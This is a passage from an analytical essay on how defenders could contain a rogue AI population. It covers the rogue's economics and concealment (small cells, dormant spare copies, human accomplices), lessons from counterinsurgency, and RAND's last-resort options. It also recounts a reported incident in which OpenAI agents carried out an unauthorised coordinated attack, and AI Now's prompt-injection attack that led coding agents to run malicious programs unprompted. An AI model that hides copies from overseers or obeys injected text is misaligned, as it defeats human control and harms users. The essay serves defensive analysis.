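If copies earn 20% more than their rent, r is 1.2, and with no shutdowns the population doubles every 3.8 months. It stops growing if defenders shut down 17% of the copies each month. Defenders do not have to find every copy at once, but they must keep searching, because the surviving population starts to grow again when the search stops. The rogue can also store spare copies cheaply on ordinary disks, where they stay inactive until something starts them, so destroying every running copy might not end the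 problem.

The margin may be hard to earn. A rogue doing lawful work, such as programming, would compete with companies that sell the same kind of AI openly and so have no concealment costs. If competition pushes the price of the work down to the cost of running the model, r falls to about 1, and any extra cost of concealment makes the population shrink. Karnofsky similarly argued that safe AI could hamper a rogue by competing with it for money.

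Crime may pay better, but each theft gives the police and the victim something to investigate. A rogue AI is also easy to cheat. It might hire a person to open accounts in their own name, and that person could keep the money. If it loses 10% of its income this way, r drops from 1.2 to 1.08 and the doubling time rises from 3.8 to 9 months.

The rogue also has to grow faster than the defenders to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled it every six months. A rogue that doubled every nine months would fall further behind. Even one that started with 1/310 of the defenders' computing power and doubled every 3.8 months would need about seven years to catch up if both sides kept growing at those rates.

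Neither side is likely to do so for that long. A rogue that learned to write much better software could get more from each processor, and one large theft could replace years of gradual growth. Still, the calculation shows that a rogue would need more than modest profits from ordinary work to overtake a majority that is growing quickly.

### Lessons from covert groups

People who run illegal organisations face a similar problem. *The terrorist's dilemma*, by the political scientist Shapiro, is mainly about how terrorist groups control their members and whether their methods create weaknesses that governments can exploit. It draws on the groups' own internal documents.

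Members of a terrorist group may waste money or carry out attacks their leaders do not want, so successful leaders keep detailed records of pay, plans and spending. Boing Boing (2013), summarising an article by Shapiro, gives the IRA and al Qaeda as examples. When a government captures the leaders, the group often collapses. A group without such control does even worse, because its attacks overlap and it loses control of its spending.

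OpenAI's agents left a similar trail, because the notes and files they kept to share their work later helped the people investigating them.

The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac model this trade-off in *How to Organize Crime* (2006), starting from the fact that criminals have to enforce their own agreements. Sharing information widely makes it easier for members to cooperate, but it exposes more of the organisation when the police catch somebody. The best structure may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on the circumstances.

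A simple example shows how much the structure could matter to a rogue AI. It has 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of discovery every month. When defenders find one copy, they use its records to find every other copy in its cell and shut them all down. The last column assumes, as before, that copies earn 20% more than their rent.

| Copies in each cell | Share lost each month | Monthly change in population |
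|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +19% |
| 10 | 10% | +9% |
| 18 | 17% | Almost none |
| 50 | 39% | −27% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | Practically certain destruction |

On these numbers, a population with cells of more than 18 copies shrinks. Small cells are safer, but they get no help from other cells. In July a single message board let about 1,200 agents work together. If OpenAI had been reading the board and ready to act, the board would have exposed nearly all of them at once. In cells of ten, they would have been harder to find but would probably have achieved less.

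Covert groups can change their structure under pressure. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, studied a Montreal drug-smuggling network that police watched for two years. The police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the end, and the researchers used intercepted messages to reconstruct how the smugglers reacted.

The network became less centralised, and different people became important to it. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, which usually looks like a strength, may have made the network's eventual collapse worse under such close surveillance. If so, the police benefited from seeing clearly how the smugglers adapted.

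Defenders might copy this approach by cancelling some of a rogue AI's accounts and watching where it goes for replacements. They would learn more about the population than by immediately shutting down every copy they found, but they would also give it more time. Waiting two years was reasonable against smugglers who could lose 11 shipments and carry on much as before, but it would be reckless against an AI population that doubled every few months or was preparing a single decisive attack.

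### What changes when the members are copies

Some of these difficulties come from human disloyalty. Terrorists and smugglers may steal from their group or inform on it. Copies of one AI that share a single aim would have less reason to do either, so they would need fewer records to check one another's honesty. They could also make agreements among themselves without a court to enforce them.

Whether copies of a rogue AI cooperate depends on what the AI wants. If each copy cares mainly about its own survival, their interests differ. OpenAI's agents sometimes got in each other's way even though nearly all ran on the same model. Still, hundreds joined the attack and none reported it. A criminal gang that recruited hundreds of strangers would probably have attracted an informer.

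Copies of an AI may also need to communicate less than members of a gang do. Two copies that lost contact could each work out where the other would go if they had the same information. After a few weeks of separate work, however, they would know different things and their guesses would no longer match. They would then have to exchange messages to coordinate anything complicated, and defenders could look for those messages as they look for a gang's.

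Being identical also gives the copies a weakness that human smugglers don't have. If defenders captured a working copy, they could run it repeatedly in different situations on a sealed computer and learn how the others were likely to behave. They might even find out where it would go if it lost contact. A trick that fooled one copy would probably fool many others.

Rogue copies still need outside help. They cannot sue a cloud provider that keeps their deposit, and their loyalty to each other does not stop a human accomplice from cheating them. Illegitimacy therefore hurts a rogue population most while it is still buying its computers and hiring people. A rogue that already controlled its own hardware and could maintain it would avoid much of this disadvantage.

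### RAND's options of last resort

If a rogue AI population spread around the world, governments might consider drastic measures. Vermeer examined options that the United States could in principle carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against a rogue AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A pulse at full strength can induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But each explosion creates a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres of the ground below. Covering a tenth of the world's land could take 150 warheads, and the atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions.

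The pulse might also leave many of the rogue AI's processors intact. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may shield their computers well. Power lines are more exposed, so a government could cripple its own electricity supply and lose the equipment it needed to respond. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for the start of a war.

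Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. He describes three approaches:

- Large network companies could stop directing traffic between networks. The United States would need to control nearly all of the biggest ones at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the internet's 13 root servers could switch them off. These servers support the system that translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
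- Governments could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still work, and there are more than 1,500 exchange points in all.

Any of these shutdowns might slow a rogue's spread, but none would remove it from the machines it already occupied. People would have to find those copies without using the internet. The shutdown could also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. A rogue that does not care about people can ignore these losses, but a lawful government has to justify them to its citizens and to other countries.

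Anyone responding to a rogue AI would also need to be sure of the facts. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping an international response.

The earlier rule for missile defence has to change here, because a shutdown does its damage even if the threat is real. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the chance that the shutdown prevents the catastrophe, and L the harm from the catastrophe divided by the harm from the shutdown. Acting is worthwhile when

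p × q × L > 1

If the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the shutdown and the shutdown has a 10% chance of preventing it, a government should act when the probability that the threat is real exceeds 20%. If the chance of success is below 2%, the government should not act even when it is certain the threat is real, so better attribution would not change the decision. The loss from human extinction would be so large that even a small chance of preventing it might justify terrible damage, but acting on a mistaken belief in the threat would then cause enormous harm.

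Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One idea, which he calls "digital vermin", is a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses up the processing power a rogue AI needs. It would also take that power from the computers' owners. Ideally it would have an off switch, but a rogue might find and use it.

Another idea is a "hunter/killer" AI that would enter infected computers and remove the rogue. It would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer warns that this may be impossible, because the guardrails that keep it under control might prevent it from competing. It would also have to break into computers around the world, including many whose owners had not agreed.

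Governments or companies could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue would have to get past other people's defences to steal each machine. Vermeer suggests that this might make up for the hunter/killer's constraints, if an AI's capability depends in practice on its computing power. The half of OpenAI's capacity that went to research would amount to about 150 times as many processors as a $100 million rogue would have. This advantage would help most with work that more processors can speed up, such as analysing the rogue's code, and much less if the hunter/killer had to wait for a court in each country before touching a machine.

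Vermeer concludes that preventing a crisis matters most, but that governments should also plan with other countries beforehand so that they can respond locally and together. Local responses also make sense against a rogue AI that rents its computers, because a cloud provider can close its account. Five companies own 71% of the processors and could check who is using them. But the other 29% is equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, about a thousand times as many as a rogue AI could rent for $100 million a year.

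## Counterinsurgency and the arithmetic of numbers

Governments with large armies have often failed to defeat small groups of guerrillas, so even a thousand-to-one advantage in processors may not guarantee victory. Counterinsurgency is a government's effort to defeat an armed rebellion. The government's soldiers usually wear uniforms, defend fixed places and have some duty to spare civilians. Insurgents hide among those civilians and choose when to attack. Since the 1960s, analysts have used equations that date from the First World War to calculate how large a numerical advantage a government needs to make up for these handicaps.

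### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed two simple models of combat in which each side's losses depend on the size of the opposing force. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) notes that military analysts widely use his equations to calculate losses in larger simulations.

Let B be the number of fighters on the larger side and G the number on the smaller side. β and α measure how effective each of their fighters is. In the first model, everyone can see an enemy and aim, so each fighter disables opponents at a constant rate:

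dB/dt = −αG

dG/dt = −βB

Dividing one equation by the other gives βB dB = αG dG. Integrating shows that βB² − αG² stays constant throughout the battle, so the larger side wins if βB² is greater than αG² at the start. This is called the square law because numbers are squared, which reflects that a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. The article *The war through the lens of mathematics* concludes that doubling a force's numbers is worth more than doubling its efficiency.

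In the second model, neither side can see the other, so both fire into the area where they think the enemy is. The number of hits now depends on how many targets that area contains as well as on how many people are shooting:

dB/dt = −αBG

dG/dt = −βBG

Here βB − αG stays constant, which is the linear law, and the larger side wins if βB is greater than αG. Extra fighters still add firepower, but they also give the enemy more targets. The same law describes a series of duels in a narrow pass, where most of the larger army has to wait to fight.

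Suppose 1,000 defenders face 100 attackers, and rules make each defender 50 times less effective than an attacker, so β is 1 and α is 50. Under the square law, the defenders' strength is 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the attackers' is 50 × 100² = 500,000, so the defenders win with about 707 survivors. Under the linear law, the defenders' strength is 1,000 and the attackers' is 50 × 100 = 5,000, so all the defenders die and 80 attackers survive.

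| Each defender is less effective by a factor of | Majority needed if both sides aim | Majority needed if both sides fire blind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50 | 7.1 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 9,800 | 99 to 1 | 9,800 to 1 |

Under the linear law, constraints would have to waste nearly 99% of the defenders' effort to cancel a 99-to-1 majority, as estimated earlier. Under the square law, they would have to waste 99.99% of it.

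But the square law applies only if the whole majority can act against the minority at once, and in most cyber defence it can't. If 10,000 companies each run their own defensive AI and an intruder attacks one of them, the other 9,999 systems usually do nothing.

### When only one side can aim

Guerrillas in an ambush can see the soldiers, while the soldiers can only fire into the trees. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, combined the two laws to describe this situation:

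dB/dt = −αG

dG/dt = −βBG

B is now the number of government soldiers and G the number of guerrillas. The first equation comes from the square law, because the guerrillas aim. α is the number of soldiers that each guerrilla hits per minute. The second comes from the linear law, because the soldiers fire blind. β is the rate at which one soldier's fire hits any particular guerrilla:

β = shots per minute × (area that a guerrilla exposes ÷ area that the soldiers fire into)

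Dividing and integrating as before shows that βB² − 2αG stays the same. The government therefore wins only if, at the start,

βB² > 2αG

Suppose both sides fire at the same rate and a guerrilla hits a soldier with one shot in ten. Each guerrilla exposes 0.2 square metres somewhere in 1,000 square metres of forest, so a blind shot has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting him. β is then 1/500 of α, and the government needs B² to exceed 1,000 × G. Against ten guerrillas it needs more than 100 soldiers.

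Better intelligence raises β by reducing the area that the soldiers have to fire into.

| Area in which the soldiers know the guerrillas are | Soldiers needed to match ten guerrillas |
|---|---|
| 1,000 square metres | 100 |
| 250 square metres | 50 |
| 40 square metres | 20 |
| 10 square metres | 10 |

To halve the number of soldiers it needs, the government has to reduce the area to a quarter. In this model, doubling the army does as much good as making intelligence four times as precise. Intelligence may still be the better investment, since one informant can narrow a search by much more than a factor of four. If the soldiers learn exactly where each guerrilla is, they can aim too, and the square law applies to both sides.

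Hiding helps small groups most. In the original area of 1,000 square metres, the government needs a ten-to-one majority against ten guerrillas but only equal numbers against 1,000, because blind fire into a crowded forest usually hits somebody. The force ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to who will win. A rogue AI that could achieve its goals with a few well-hidden copies would have the same advantage as a small guerrilla group.

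Deitchman showed that guerrillas could defeat a force with more people and better weapons overall, but that the regular force could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes. The same numbers illustrate why group size matters. If 1,000 soldiers meet 40 guerrillas all at once, the soldiers win and lose about 20 people. If the government spreads the soldiers over 20 posts of 50, and the guerrillas attack one post at a time, the guerrillas lose an average of 2.5 people per attack. They can destroy 15 posts and kill 750 soldiers before the odds become even.

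Real garrisons would retreat or call for help long before that. Still, a government that has to protect 20 places cannot easily keep its army in one place, and the guerrillas need to attack only one. Successful governments had needed many soldiers for each guerrilla, and Deitchman concluded that it would be extremely difficult to reduce those ratios.

Defensive software can overcome some of this difficulty. A government may need hours to move soldiers between posts, but a defensive AI that recognises an intruder on one network can send a description of it to thousands of others in seconds. Whether those networks accept the description and act on it depends on prior agreements.

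### Force that creates new enemies

In Deitchman's model, the guerrillas do not recruit and the soldiers' stray shots harm no bystanders. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman (2009) modelled a harder case, in which poorly aimed force harms bystanders and leads some people to join the insurgency.

A simplified calculation shows how this can make a majority useless. Let μ be the share of government strikes that hit an insurgent, and suppose every other strike harms a bystander. If each harmed bystander leads ρ people to join the insurgents, the average strike changes the number of insurgents by

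ρ(1 − μ) − μ

The insurgency shrinks only if μ is greater than ρ/(1 + ρ).

| New insurgents for each bystander harmed | Share of strikes that must hit insurgents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |

This condition does not depend on the number of soldiers. If 40% of strikes hit insurgents and each mistake creates one new insurgent, 100 strikes remove 40 insurgents and create 60, a net gain of 20. An army ten times as large could carry out 1,000 strikes and add 200. A government in this position should improve its aim or hold its fire before it sends more troops.

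Success can also make the remaining insurgents harder to find. Suppose 60% of strikes succeed when there are 1,000 insurgents, and this share falls in proportion to their number. If each harmed bystander leads to half a new insurgent on average, strikes reduce the number of insurgents until about 556 remain, when they start creating as many as they remove.

This feedback would work differently with a rogue AI. If a defensive AI shuts down someone's computer by mistake, that person does not become another copy of the rogue. But they may uninstall the defence, refuse to share records or demand a law against automatic shutdowns, much as the US Air Force restricted Patriot after Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. In Deitchman's terms, the mistake lowers β because the defenders can see less.

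### How many troops governments have needed

Military planners have tried two rules of thumb. One sets a ratio of soldiers to insurgents. The other, popularized by the analyst James Quinlivan, sets a ratio of security forces to inhabitants, commonly 20 for every 1,000. In a country of 25 million people, the second rule requires 500,000 soldiers and police, whether there are 5,000 insurgents or 50,000.

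Counting inhabitants makes sense if the main job is to protect them. A defensive AI has a similar problem, because the number of hospitals, banks and power stations that need protection does not fall when there are fewer copies of the rogue AI.

The evidence for 20 per 1,000 was thin. Quinlivan had relied on just 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). The US Army nevertheless endorsed his approach in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, at a low point in the Iraq war. According to a history of the rule in Small Wars Journal, the 2009 joint manual kept the idea of troop density but left out the number. The revised manuals of 2013 and 2014 contained no benchmarks for troop numbers.

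Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested the rule statistically in 2011 on a larger set of campaigns and found no reliable threshold at 20 per 1,000. But analysts have found a significant relationship between troop density and results when they count only the people living where the fighting takes place and treat a stalemate as a success for the government. Much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

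Other research has looked for force requirements that vary with the situation. According to an article published by the U.S. Army, a government needs more forces where the population is larger or the insurgency more intense, and fewer overall where more of them are local. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, a historical comparison, finds that foreign expeditions need more troops per inhabitant than governments fighting at home, and that strategies built on protecting the population need more than strategies aimed at the enemy. A government that exercises restraint therefore seems to need more troops, at least at first.

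None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a particular government sent more troops. Governments often send reinforcements when they are losing, which makes large armies look less useful than they are. Rich, stable governments can afford larger armies and may have other advantages, which has the opposite effect.

### What RAND found in 71 insurgencies

The most ambitious comparison is *Paths to Victory*, a 2013 RAND study of 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. Paul, who led the study, explains in a summary of the same name that the researchers wrote a history of each conflict and recorded nearly 300 factors. They set aside 12 conflicts that the end of colonialism or apartheid had largely decided. In the remaining 59, they tested 24 ideas about how to defeat an insurgency and found strong support for 17.

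Governments won 28 of the 59 conflicts. Every winning government reduced the insurgents' supply of people, weapons and money, showed that it was committed to winning, and adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government did all three. Eleven of the 31 losers also adapted in the decisive phase, so adapting was not enough without the other two.

No government won without first becoming strong enough to stop the insurgents from fighting as a regular army. But in every case where the size and quality of the government's forces made a difference, quality mattered more, according to The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Foreign troops didn't clearly help. Governments with foreign forces on their side won 14 of 28 conflicts, and a large foreign army did about as well as a few advisers with air support. But when foreign professional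 troops also fought for the insurgents, no government won without foreign ground troops on its side.

Insurgents won every conflict in which the government under threat lacked commitment, however much its allies wanted to win, as Paul and his colleague Colin Clarke explain in Good Authority's *A broad approach to countering the Islamic State* (2014). Cyber defence has a similar weakness. The experts fighting Conficker cared a great deal about cleaning infected machines, but many owners did not, and their machines stayed infected.

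The RAND results may make the separation between winners and losers look neater than it is. A researcher who knows that an army won may more readily describe it as committed. With nearly 300 factors and only 59 conflicts, some combination of factors will probably fit the past very well by chance.

*Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) assessed Afghanistan against a list of 15 good and 11 bad factors that had perfectly separated past winners from losers. A panel of experts found eight of the good factors and six of the bad ones there in early 2013, for a score of +2, which equalled the lowest score of any past winner. The Afghan government collapsed in 2021.

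The researchers had not predicted a victory. They warned that conditions might change when foreign forces handed over responsibility, and that every past winner had fewer than six bad factors. But planners should not treat a score as a forecast if it can change from winning to losing when an ally leaves.

### Whether restraint helps

Supporters of restraint argue that it wins cooperation. Insurgents need food, money and hiding places, and soldiers need residents to tell them where the insurgents are. RAND traces the idea that the population is the "key terrain" to reports by two French veterans of the war in Algeria. In 2014, Paul and Clarke applied it to Iraq, where they thought the Islamic State was benefiting from Sunni Muslims' anger at their government. Some Sunnis joined the group, some supplied it, and others did not resist it. Paul and Clarke recommended sharing power, so that Sunnis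 would prefer the government to the insurgents.

Hazelton (2021), in *Bullets Not Ballots*, disputes this account of how governments win. She re-examined five famous successes that people often credit to good government, including the British campaign in Malaya and the defeat of the Dhofar rebellion in Oman. She argues that the governments won by using force against civilians and making deals with rival elites, rather than through democratic reform.

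Her argument is partly compatible with RAND's results. A government can cut off an insurgency's supplies either by persuading farmers not to feed it or by moving them away at gunpoint. RAND's finding that every winner reduced the insurgents' support does not show which method works better. In the same set of conflicts, campaigns aimed mainly at the enemy failed more often than they succeeded and almost always involved atrocities. That counts against brutality as a general policy, though some brutal governments won.

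The history therefore gives stronger support for cutting off supplies than for restraint. This is fairly good news for defence against a rogue AI, because a cloud provider can close a fraudulent account without winning anyone over or frightening anyone.

Deitchman's equation also suggests that restraint helps when it reduces the area soldiers have to search by a larger proportion than it reduces their rate of fire, because β depends on the rate of fire divided by that area. Suppose a rule against firing near houses halves the soldiers' rate of fire, but grateful residents provide information that reduces the search area to a quarter. β doubles, and the government needs about 29% fewer soldiers. If the information reduces the area only to three quarters, β falls by a third and the government needs about 22% more soldiers.

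A defensive AI faces the same choice. A company might promise that its system will never read private messages. The system would then miss some intruders on each network, but more organisations might install it and report what it found. If the promise halved the detection rate on each network but tripled the number of organisations that installed the system, it would find 50% more intruders overall. The company would gain nothing from the promise if nobody believed it.

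### Where a rogue AI differs from an insurgency

The comparison works best while a rogue AI is hiding and the defenders have many places to protect. Deitchman's model then applies to both sides, and better information can help more than a larger force. RAND's evidence on commitment also fits the July 2026 attack. OpenAI had far more computers than its agents did, but its staff let the test continue after seeing the agents' unauthorised activity.

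But an insurgency usually gives the government time to learn. Several of the winning governments in RAND's study were too weak at first to stop the insurgents from fighting openly, and some adapted badly for years before they won. A rogue AI that copied itself quickly could outgrow the defenders during a much shorter delay, as the worms of 2003 did. The defenders could copy their systems too, but would first have to notice the threat and agree on a response.

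Insurgents also depend on people in ways that a rogue AI may not. They have to recruit fighters, and many hope to govern the population they hide in. A rogue AI needs processors and perhaps human accomplices. A fair government might persuade the accomplices to inform on the AI, but treating people well would not make a copied program surrender. Fair treatment would help mainly by encouraging computer owners and companies to report suspicious activity and give defenders access to their systems.

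Lanchester's and Deitchman's equations also describe battles in which each side gradually wears the other down. A rogue AI that could win with a single strike, such as releasing a pathogen, would not need to defeat the defenders' forces. Outnumbering the rogue 100 to 1 would still help the defenders find it before it struck, but the equations could not be used to predict the outcome.

### Why police usually prevail

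Policing is a more encouraging example of a rule-bound majority. Police officers need legal grounds to search a house, may use only limited force and have to prove their case in court. Criminals ignore all of this, and many crimes go unsolved. Yet criminals do not come close to taking over most stable countries, even though these countries usually have only a few police officers per 1,000 people.

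The police can manage with so few officers because most people help them. Victims report crimes, witnesses identify suspects, and banks refuse suspicious payments. Most people also obey the law when no officer is watching, so the side upholding the law is much larger than the police force. Where residents fear a gang more than they trust the police, they stop talking to the police, and a small gang can control a neighbourhood.

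Repetition also favours the police. A burglar with a 10% chance of being caught each time has only about a 12% chance of getting away with 20 burglaries. A rogue AI that had to steal money every week to pay for its computers would face similar odds if defenders could use one discovery to shut down the rest of its operation.

Police forces can also succeed without stopping every crime, because a country can survive many burglaries. If a rogue AI needed only one successful attack to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of catching it in time would leave a 90% chance of disaster. Where a single crime would be intolerable, such as the theft of a nuclear weapon, governments use walls, locks and guards to prevent it rather than relying on catching the thief afterwards.

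## Defensive software with sweeping powers

People help the police partly because the police have limited powers. Some proposals for defensive AI would loosen its limits by giving it deeper access to the machines it protects, letting it act instantly or without human approval, or removing its refusals. Ordinary security software already has deep access and updates instantly, and in July 2024 a mistake in one product disabled millions of the computers it was protecting.

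### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon, called the sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), running there lets the sensor see programs starting and files changing anywhere on the machine, and block malicious ones. It also lets the sensor load early when the computer starts, before malware can get in. However, an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

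CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out smaller files that specified which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that these files let Falcon respond to new attacks without a change to the sensor's code. CrowdStrike checked the files automatically but did not release them in stages, and customers had no comparable control over when they arrived.

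At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file required the sensor to examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. The mismatch dated from February, but nobody had noticed it because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read it.

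CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted health care and government agencies.

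Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the corrected version. Staff had to delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted machines sometimes needed a recovery key as well. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It had more than 97% of its Windows sensors back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, with the remaining gap within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the share of affected machines back online was lower. Criminals also circulated malware disguised as recovery instructions and Falcon updates.

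CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, starting with a small test group, and lets customers decide when to install them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of machines first and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

A staged release also delays protection for everyone else. Suppose it takes an extra hour, one file in 1,000 has a fault this bad, and a crash does as much harm as an infection. The delay is worthwhile unless an attack would take over more than about 0.1% of the machines in that hour. CrowdStrike sent the July file as part of its regular operations, so waiting an hour would probably have done little harm. An hour would be far too long against a worm as fast as Slammer. A security company could keep an instant channel for emergencies, but its staff would then be using its least tested process under the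 most pressure.

CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. But an attacker who gained control of a security company's updates would not need a bug, because millions of machines install those updates automatically.

### How an attacker can turn a defensive agent against its user

An attacker may also be able to mislead a defensive AI without taking over the company that supplies it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and the public interest, demonstrated this in an attack it calls "Friendly Fire" and published the results in *Double Agents* on 8 July 2026.

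Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a common defensive task, checking someone else's software for security problems. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that they used four models in modes that let the agents approve their own commands. An attacker who controlled the software under review could get the agent to run a malicious program on the user's computer without warning the user or asking permission. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had responded to ITPro when it published the article.

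The attack worked because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text in the material it is examining. It worked unchanged on models from both companies, so asking one company's agent to check the other's might not have helped.

AI Now concludes that developers cannot fix this within the models, and advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. This goes further than the experiment, which shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed or whether a more restricted agent would resist it. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that the findings should not rule out defensive uses of AI.

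In its more detailed advice, AI Now warns more narrowly against agents that read untrusted material and can also run any command or reach critical systems. Taking away those powers would prevent the worst damage. An attacker might still fool the agent into reporting that harmful software is safe, so AI Now also warns against relying on the agent's output for security decisions.

AI Now doubts that human approval would solve the problem, because people who have to approve many commands in a hurry may stop reading them. This is plausible, since Patriot crews also trusted their computer too readily. But in the demonstration, the agents approved their own commands, so it did not test how well people would have done.

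### Which defenders get fewer refusals

Defenders have a more immediate complaint about guardrails, which stopped Hugging Face from using leading commercial models to analyse the July 2026 attack. But removing guardrails for everyone would also help attackers. An alternative is differential access, which means controlling who can use AI with strong hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer can choose among three approaches to differential access, depending on how dangerous the model is.

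| Approach | Most suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk models | Defenders who pass checks | Checks are complicated and discourage some users |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk models | A few closely monitored organisations | Most defenders cannot use the model directly |

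The developer also has to consider how securely a defender would handle the model and how many people depend on that defender's work. Even under the strictest approach, a trusted operator could use the model to test a hospital's defences and give the hospital the results.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered individuals automated identity checks. In April it added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

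OpenAI later renamed its programme Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can improve security for others. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* allowed approved organisations to use their access only for internal security work, not in products for customers.

Anthropic widened its own access in October 2026. The table shows the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December.

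| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on power grids or payment systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

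Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also warns that approved users may still be refused help with some permitted work.

A two-day review causes little trouble for an organisation that applies in advance. But Hugging Face's analysis took only hours, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack might wait longer for permission than the analysis would take. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider takes about five more business days.

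The process can be faster for some people. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. It suggests that early approvals favoured people with published work and ties to an organisation. This is only one person's experience, but Anthropic's rules for the Red Team tier also favour established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers.

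Anthropic may exclude organisations that it cannot verify or whose main business is not defence. In its October guidance, Anthropic said it also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government, so a foreign company that needs this tier depends partly on that government. Anthropic says the Defense tier is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

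The security requirements exclude other organisations. Even the Defense tier requires a second login check and access keys that the organisation replaces at least weekly, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026. Organisations that have trouble changing default passwords are among the least likely to qualify, although they are among those that need help most. They can instead hire a security firm that has permission to use the model for clients, as long as the clients never operate it themselves.

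There is good evidence that attackers misuse commercial models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with AI agents doing roughly 80–90% of the work. There is little public evidence about misuse by approved defenders. The programmes are new, and outsiders would struggle to detect misuse. Anthropic normally keeps approved users' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw their access.

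Approving more defenders also gives thieves more accounts to steal. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over each organisation's account in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 4% with 40 organisations, and a theft is almost certain with 10,000. The developer can at least close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

### Open-weight models for everyone else

Defenders who cannot get approval can use an open-weight model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open models make cyber defence easier and therefore increase safety. His example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack.

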